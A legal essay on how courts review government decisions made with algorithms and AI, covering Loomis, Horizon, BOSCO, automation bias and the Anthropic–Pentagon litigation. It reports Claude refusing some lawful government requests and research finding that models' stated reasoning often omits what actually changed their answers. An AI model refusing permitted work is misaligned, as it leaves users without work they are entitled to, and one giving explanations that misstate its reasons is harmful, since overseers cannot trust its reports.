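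The personnel office then withdrew the access, adopted new procedures and asked Cote to dismiss the case as moot. She refused in December 2025, saying the government could rescind its new policies once the case was over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. After DOGE expired in July 2026, the government again argued that the case was moot.

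On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that the access had been unlawful because the personnel office had not shown that DOGE staff needed the records and had bypassed its own security rules. She rejected the mootness argument because the agency still defended its original decisions and a related office, the US DOGE Service, was still operating. She also observed that the timing of the agency's reforms seemed to follow the lawsuit's deadlines, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

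The workers won 20 months after suing, when the access had already ended. Cote has yet to decide whether to impose permanent restrictions or order the deletion of any extracted data. The agency had investigated itself and found no evidence that DOGE staff copied the records outside the agency. The June 2025 injunction probably protected the workers more in practice than the final ruling did.

In March 2026 a judge in Washington accepted that two unions and an advocacy group had standing to challenge DOGE's access to Treasury payment data. The groups lost because they had not identified a "final agency action", which the main American statute on judicial review requires, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports. Later that month another Washington judge declined to rule for either side in a case about DOGE's access to data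 at two other agencies. The parties still disagreed about basic facts, including whether the agencies had changed their access policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*.

AI systems could make it harder to show that a decision is final and that the dispute is still live. An agency might switch on a model without issuing a formal decision, leaving nothing "final" to challenge. Software also changes often, so officials could replace the disputed version during the lawsuit and argue that the claim concerns a system they no longer use.

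### Why a trained model may have no reason to give

A trained model is harder to check than Robodebt's averaging. To make one, developers give software thousands of past cases, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs closely match the past results. To score a new applicant, the model combines her details with those weights. The program may contain no rule for marking down people who miss appointments, even if the model behaves as though it did. An order like the one in BOSCO would therefore reveal much less about a trained model, because the source code mostly describes how to combine the weights, while the model's behaviour depends on the weights themselves and the data that produced them.

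Officials can still ask which details would have changed the result, but there may be more than one answer. Suppose the council's model takes nine points off anyone who has missed hospital appointments and also has no recent letter from a specialist. Ruth fits both descriptions, so she scores 41 instead of 50, which would have qualified her. She would have scored 50 if she had either kept her appointments or sent a letter. The council can truthfully tell her that a letter would have secured the grant, without mentioning the appointments. The missing letter is a respectable reason for refusal, while counting missed appointments against someone with a fluctuating illness may be irrational. A real model can contain thousands of such combinations, so an authority can have many respectable reasons to choose from.

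A language model can produce an explanation of its decision on request, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what led to the decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the model's written reasoning about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but a judge would still need independent evidence before treating the explanation as the reason for the decision.

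American courts strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", so they must assess the agency's reasoning. The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence* compares a model's unreliable explanation to pretext, since in both cases the stated reason may differ from the actual one. Pretext normally involves someone who knows the real reason and hides it, though. An official using a model may unknowingly pass on a false explanation, and cross-examining the official would not expose it.

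People also give reasons that differ from their real ones, and judges have always had to work with that. A model is easier to investigate in one respect, because an expert can run it again with one detail changed or compare its results for thousands of similar applicants. Nobody can do that with an official's memory of a past decision. But the expert needs access to the model, and the company that built it may refuse.

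### What trade secrecy kept from claimants

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by supervision. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighed its inputs or calculated the scores, because the developer considered this a trade secret (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, 2017).

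In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected Loomis's claim that it was unfair to use a score produced by a secret method in sentencing him. Loomis could check the answers and criminal record used in the assessment, and the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the report must warn them that the method is secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

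The limits do little to make the score testable. An expert witness had testified that the trial court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge who is warned about secrecy knows to be careful but still cannot tell how far the score might be wrong. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but no one can verify it. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote separately that judges who consider such tools must explain their reasoning on the record. She added that her court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case.

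A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept secret calculations. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The software company SAS kept the method secret from the teachers and the district, according to Courthouse News. According to Midpage's summary of the case, *Houston Federation of Teachers*, the district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate their own.

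The US Constitution requires fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim on this point to go to trial. Judge Stephen Smith noted that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could produce a wrong score, and that the teachers had no way to discover the error. He did not order the software company SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public employer cannot give its staff a fair hearing while it relies on a secret method, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the secret intact. The district later settled, so no trial tested the scores.

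Smith's solution seems better than the one in *Loomis* because the company keeps its secret and the authority bears the consequences of buying a product it cannot explain. The solution works less well when a private company makes the decision, because constitutional rules on fair procedure generally do not apply.

EU law gives people some rights against private companies, and an Austrian dispute tested how far those rights extend. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, named in the judgment only as CK, because a credit company's automated system had assessed her as unable to afford it. The credit company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly. The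 city authority responsible for enforcement then decided that the company had done enough, even though it had supplied nothing more.

The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The judges suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much CK can see. Austria could not have a general rule denying access to such material.

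This gives companies less control over what stays secret. But a company giving the kind of explanation the judges suggested can pick the most innocent change that would have altered the result, as Ruth's two missing points of evidence show. CK's case also shows why someone needs to check the company's account, since she had reason to doubt it only because it contradicted the refusal she had received.

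| Claimant | What the claimant could see or gained a right to see | What remained hidden or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis (2016) | His scores and the personal information behind them | How COMPAS weighed the information |
| Houston teachers (2017) | Their own scores | The code, equations and underlying data |
| SCHUFA loan applicant (2023) | Her score and an outline of the method | The factors and weights; the court left the extent of disclosure open |
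| CK (2025) | An intelligible explanation of how the company used her data | Any trade secrets that a regulator or court decides to protect |
| Civio (2025) | BOSCO's specification, test results and source code | Applicants' personal data, which Civio did not need |

The Spanish and EU courts required different disclosures because they were solving different problems. Civio wanted to check whether a program followed the regulations for everyone, and the Spanish court found an explanation inadequate without the code. In the EU case, CK needed to understand one decision well enough to contest it, so a formula alone was not enough without an explanation. A person challenging a trained model may need both an explanation and some way to test whether it is true.

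### Horizon: when courts presumed that the computer was right

English criminal courts once required the prosecution to prove that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer worked correctly unless there was evidence that it did not.

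In the same year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. It soon showed shortfalls that sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent contractors, could not explain. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of these prosecutions. Some defendants pleaded guilty to avoid prison.

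A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of errors, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

Sub-postmasters exposed the faults by comparing their experiences and persisting. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published some of their stories in 2009, and independent investigators later identified defects. Then 555 claimants, led by former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's logs of known errors, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

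The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, ruling that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, an extraordinary step that avoided hundreds of separate appeals. The Ministry of Justice only began asking for evidence on how to reform the presumption in January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's findings.

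The presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose Horizon's error logs both contributed to these convictions. Defendants could have used the logs to challenge Horizon, but the presumption meant that withholding them helped the prosecutor. Restoring the old rule would create work in every case involving a bank statement or phone record. Some lawyers and computer scientists have suggested that a party relying on disputed software should first hand over its records of known errors, which would have helped Misra without requiring proof that every computer works.

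A court could make the mistake of treating an AI model like any other machine that normally works. A calculator's record of a million right answers is strong evidence that its next answer will be right, but a model that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about nearly everyone with a rare illness, and this would not show in its overall record.

### When an official signs the recommendation

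Many government systems produce a score or recommendation for an official to approve, and the official may trust it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the idea to research on airline cockpits. An official can make an error of omission by missing a problem because the software did not flag it, or an error of commission by following its bad advice.

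The evidence from public administration is mixed. A 2012 review of 74 papers from various fields found that automation bias was fairly robust. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc later ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which 2,854 participants decided which teachers' contracts a school should renew. Participants received numerical predictions of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the predictions came from an algorithm, and others that they came from a human expert. In none of the experiments were people more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and in the third, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. The researchers linked the third result to the childcare benefits scandal, which had just received heavy news coverage.

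In one of the experiments, participants were more likely to rely on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than when the name was Dutch. An official who overrides the software only when it favours a minority applicant could make the system more discriminatory while appearing to supervise it.

The Dutch results do not rule out automation bias among officials who use a system every day. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that it may appear once people get used to the software and lose their initial scepticism. Heavy workloads and outputs that are hard to verify also increase the risk. If Ruth's officer approved 300 scores in a four-hour afternoon, each applicant got an average of 48 seconds. Such figures would help her lawyers, but councils may not record them. A high rate of agreement between officer and model would not prove bias, because an officer who checked each score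 carefully would also usually agree with an accurate model.

English law expects officials to inform themselves before deciding. The House of Lords established this in the *Tameside* case in 1976, after a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable, mainly because teachers might refuse to help select pupils, and ordered the council to abandon it. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

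Huq argues that this duty applies when AI materially influences a decision, and that officials should then inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the applicant's circumstances. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. Ruth's officer could not test the system personally, but the council could ask the vendor how well the model performs for people whose illnesses fluctuate, or run its own trial.

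However, *Tameside* gives authorities a lot of discretion. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides what inquiries to make. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those inquiries, even if further checks would have been sensible. Ruth would have a strong case if the council had bought the model without asking for any test results, but a weaker one if it had a report showing good overall accuracy and had never examined fluctuating conditions.

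Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts look more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because information about reliability becomes central once officials rely heavily on a system. Huq's approach requires less change in the law but leaves much to the individual judge. Craig's approach would give claimants a clearer standard, particularly where a vendor's secrecy makes it easy for an authority to stop asking questions.

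### Can judges review the process and leave the model alone?

Judges regularly review decisions about medicine, engineering and finance without being experts in those fields, because they look at how the authority reached its decision. On this view, they can review AI decisions the same way, without understanding the model.

The cases partly support this. Judge Smith did not need SAS's equations to see that teachers could not contest their scores, and British judges did not need to understand facial recognition to find that the police had too much discretion. Kazim and Tomlinson make a similar point about individual decisions. If an official ignored Ruth's medical letter, a judge can say so without deciding whether automation bias was the cause.

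The approach works badly when the fault lies inside the software and the procedure around it looks sound. In the BOSCO litigation, a lower court accepted the government's argument that the program was only a tool and that judges could still review each resulting decision. But BOSCO gave rejected applicants no reasons, so a person wrongly refused had little basis for a challenge. The Tribunal Supremo recognised that someone had to compare the code with the regulations. Horizon is a harder case still, because the defendants had lawyers, hearings and juries, but no one could establish whether money was missing without evidence about the software.

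Reviewing only the process also makes it easy for an authority to comply on paper. A council could commission an impact assessment, train its staff and have them tick a box to confirm they had considered the file, while the model went on scoring people like Ruth too low. Judges can require better evidence without learning to read a model's weights. They can ask for the model's error rates among different groups, or for its results when it is rerun with one detail changed. Where necessary, they can use court-appointed experts or confidential disclosure.

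Some legal tests require this kind of evidence anyway. If Ruth challenged the council's whole policy, the UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling would require her to identify enough unlawful cases, and someone would have to test the model to count them.

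## How far do courts check a government that penalises an AI company?

In most of the cases so far, claimants were trying to see inside software that an authority or its supplier controlled. In 2026 the positions were reversed, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) argued that it could not trust Anthropic's model because it could not see how the model worked.

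Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a trial judge in California held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company from its supply chain.

### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,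 in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Officials also had practical worries. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation. Anthropic filed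 media reports in court that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on, because commanders then cannot be sure the technology will work.

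Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and he confirmed that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. At least the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

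On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

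### Why there were two cases

Hegseth then signed two letters designating Anthropic a risk, and Mondaq explains that each relied on a different statute.

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but only to address a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal procurement. Its definition of the risk also covers sabotage and malicious functions, but it includes acts by "any person" who may "manipulate" the technology.

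Challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* explains. Anthropic took its other claims to a federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

A clause in Section 3252 limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argued that Anthropic could avoid this limit in several ways. The clause did not keep the dispute out of court, and the government eventually filed its entire record publicly.

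| Date in 2026 | Court | Measures under review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California trial court | Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation | Blocked while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The § 4713 designation | Left in force while the case continued |
| 27 August | California trial court | The same three measures as in March | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction |
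| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The § 4713 designation | Upheld by two votes to one |

### Two emergency rulings

Judge Rita Lin issued the California injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She found that the government had probably denied the company due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and that the designation was "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", A&O Shearman reports. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute let the government brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

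The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation until it could rule, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its four-page order mostly weighed the harm on each side. Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", whereas a suspension would have involved judges in choosing the military's AI suppliers during an active conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the order on both points.

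The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the court's refusal to suspend the designation "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). National Review was right to be more cautious, because a court can leave a decision in force temporarily without finding it lawful. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who was on the panel that refused the suspension, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Courthouse News reported. In September she voted to reject it.

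### Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a risk?

In California the government first claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This claim came from a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Anthropic's technical staff testified that the company could do neither, because a deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. They said a new version reaches Pentagon systems only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it and the Pentagon has approved it.

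The government offered no evidence to the contrary and changed its argument, now saying that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same. Nothing about Anthropic's technology set it apart, which left the government with only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly and stubbornly insists on contract terms. She noted that the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions on the earlier version of the law described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements.

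The D.C. Circuit did not need to find that an adversary was involved, because Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic itself manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, Katsas considered this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

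Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should mean something underhand because it appears alongside sabotage and malicious functions. Henderson agreed in her dissent that the majority had stretched the word. She argued that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the definition (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

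The words "any person" support the majority, because Congress evidently wanted to reach people who are not enemies. But they only establish who can pose a risk, and the wording is less clear about what that person must do, which is where the judges disagreed. The majority's reading is also very broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so they all manipulate their products in Katsas's sense. Whether a developer counts as a risk would then depend largely on whether the Pentagon objects to what its models refuse.

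The two courts also focused on different facts. Lin found that Anthropic's two prohibitions for military users were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas relied on Anthropic's own statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both can be true, because a developer can train a model to refuse some tasks and separately forbid others in a contract. Trained refusals matter much more to the legal question of whether a model will perform when needed than to the question of whether its maker is a saboteur.

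### Did the Pentagon follow the required procedure?

Before using § 3252, the defence secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated that no such measures were available, but the record contains no discussion of any. The six identical notices he sent to Congress did not describe any alternatives.

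Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post, wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulations. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because an independent official or a genuine look at alternatives might have led Hegseth to decide differently.

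She also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A response could have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had remote access to Claude. In the Washington case, Anthropic (2026) stated that it received the Pentagon's formal § 4713 determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

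For this part of her judgment, Lin relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August ruling for Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, without a particular need for urgency, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. But five weeks later the same court rejected Anthropic's due process claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority concluded that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 act or the Constitution.

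### What was the real reason?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to punish people for criticising the government. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had not spoken. Pretext is a related but separate argument under administrative law, which requires agencies to give their genuine reasons.

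Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. In his public order, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also looked bad for the government. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the supporting memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

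Lin pointed to other conduct that was hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with cybersecurity uses. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

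The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned publicly for AI safety for years without being penalised, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected its terms. It said officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and raised its security approvals, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

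In Washington the majority accepted the government's explanation, finding that the government had excluded Anthropic because it refused the contract terms, not to punish its advocacy, according to PJ Media. The court had leaned this way in April, when it described Anthropic's refusal in its order as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

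Whether the motive was the refusal or the criticism depends partly on the measure. A refusal to allow all lawful uses could explain why the military would stop buying Claude, but not why an aircraft manufacturer should be forbidden to use it for payroll or why a housing regulator should drop it. Lin was reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government conceded no statute authorised. The breadth of these two measures made a wish to punish more plausible. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

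This does not fully reconcile the courts' rulings. Lin also found the § 3252 designation retaliatory, and that designation was about as narrow as the one upheld in Washington. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, during the same dispute.

### How much should judges defer on national security?

Two Supreme Court decisions differ in how far they look behind the government's stated reason for a policy. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the justices upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's hostile statements about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security purpose. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) they rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it "seems to have been contrived". Just Security observes that the two approaches conflict when an agency invokes national security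 and the evidence suggests it had another reason.

Lin followed the census decision. She acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on security, but wrote that invoking security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". At a hearing in July, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not say. Her judgment cites that refusal as a warning of where unlimited deference could lead.

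The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the defence secretary, treating the risks of a new technology as his to judge. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Judges have good reasons for this restraint, since they cannot test how Claude would perform in combat, and a mistaken order to keep using it could get people killed. But they can find pretext without military expertise, through ordinary judicial work such as comparing the date of a memo with the date of the decision it supports, or asking why an official called a company a grave threat on Monday and was close to a deal with it on Wednesday.

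The black-box argument also has no obvious limit. Lin recorded that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If opacity alone justified distrust, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company whenever it chose, and none could disprove the risk.

### What the rulings changed

The California injunction probably prevented most of the damage. Before it was issued, more than 100 business customers had raised concerns with Anthropic, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and it complied with the injunction for more than five months. In August it asked for a seven-day delay before the permanent injunction took effect.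 Lin refused because the government had not shown that compliance had caused any harm.

Anthropic's win in California was partial. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order. She also found too little evidence that some agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had made a final decision to drop Claude, although her free speech and due process rulings still covered them. Her judgment did not require anyone to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

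The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. Hegseth responded to the September ruling by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" on social media. After the ruling, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

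The courts therefore removed the harshest parts of the penalty but left the Pentagon's central aim intact. Anthropic had to defeat both designations to get back into the Pentagon's supply chain, so a company in its position can win convincingly in one court and still lose the Pentagon as a customer.

Both cases may still be open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it has now done.

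### What the split says about the judges

Much of the disagreement arises because the courts applied different statutes to different facts. Of the two statutes, only § 3252 refers to an adversary. Lin reviewed a sweeping ban and a commercial boycott that the government could not defend, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a single exclusion. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. A judge could consistently accept both courts' readings of the statutes.

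Deference seems to explain the courts' disagreement about speech and fair procedure better than statutory wording does. The same Constitution applied in both cases, but the D.C. Circuit was more willing to accept the government's account on those questions.

Some observers will prefer a simpler explanation based on who appointed the judges. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, Biden appointed Lin, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. One story on the April order, headlined *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, noted that Katsas had been deputy counsel to the president in Trump's first term and that Rao had worked in Trump's budget office.

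Across the two cases, four judges decided whether a designation was lawful, and only the two Trump appointees sided with the government. Four votes are weak evidence of a pattern, because if two of the judges had sided with the government for reasons unrelated to who appointed them, there would be a one-in-six chance that those two were the Trump appointees. The party of the appointing president matches the votes less closely, since Henderson, a Republican appointee, voted against a Republican administration.

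Even a strong pattern over hundreds of cases would not by itself show capture. Presidents choose judges whose legal views they like, so appointees tend to agree with the president who picked them even without pressure. The Washington Examiner reported in April that Katsas and Rao had leaned heavily toward national security concerns in the past. A long-held view suggests conviction, especially if they applied it under presidents of both parties. Their earlier jobs are a reason to read the opinion closely, but they held those jobs before becoming judges. Federal judges serve for life, so Trump cannot dismiss them for ruling against him.

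The signs of capture listed earlier are more informative, and this case shows few of them. The court held a public hearing, asked both sides for further written arguments and published a dissent with its judgment. A change of judge that might look suspicious cannot have decided the outcome. The docket lists Judge Robert Wilkins on the panel with Katsas and Rao on 13 March, and Henderson had replaced him by 8 April, but Katsas and Rao were already a majority and Henderson voted for Anthropic. In its August Hesai ruling, the same court also decided against the Pentagon on a national security designation, though different judges may have heard that case.

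Lin's ruling against a Republican administration likewise does not show that Democrats control her court, and Henderson reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic under a broader statute.

Later cases will provide better evidence of whether Katsas and Rao spare their allies. The majority's reading of "manipulate" would let a future Democratic administration exclude a supplier whose products limit uses that the administration considers lawful and necessary. If Katsas and Rao upheld that exclusion too, their September vote would look like the result of a consistent view of executive power. If they struck it down on similar facts, the suspicion of favouritism would be much harder to dismiss.

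## What can courts do about decisions made by AI companies?

Anthropic could accuse the Pentagon of violating the Constitution, but people who object to an AI company's own decisions need to rely on other laws because the Constitution does not bind these companies.

### Why judicial review does not reach private companies

Suppose Ruth applies to a private insurer for income protection after losing her grant, and the insurer's model also gives her 41 and rejects her. She cannot argue that the insurer exceeded its statutory powers or fettered its discretion, because Parliament gave it no such powers. A business can generally refuse a customer for a bad reason or no reason unless a law forbids it. Ruth would have to rely on disability discrimination or data protection law.

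The usual justification for treating companies differently from governments is that a company's customers can go elsewhere, while people who need a decision from the government can't. This is less convincing if every insurer buys its scores from the same supplier.

English courts sometimes review a private body that does a public job. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, a private body that regulated company takeovers with the government's support. American courts are stricter about when a private body counts as public. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a conservative publisher's claim that YouTube had violated its free speech rights by restricting the publisher's videos, because hosting speech for the public does not turn a company into the government.

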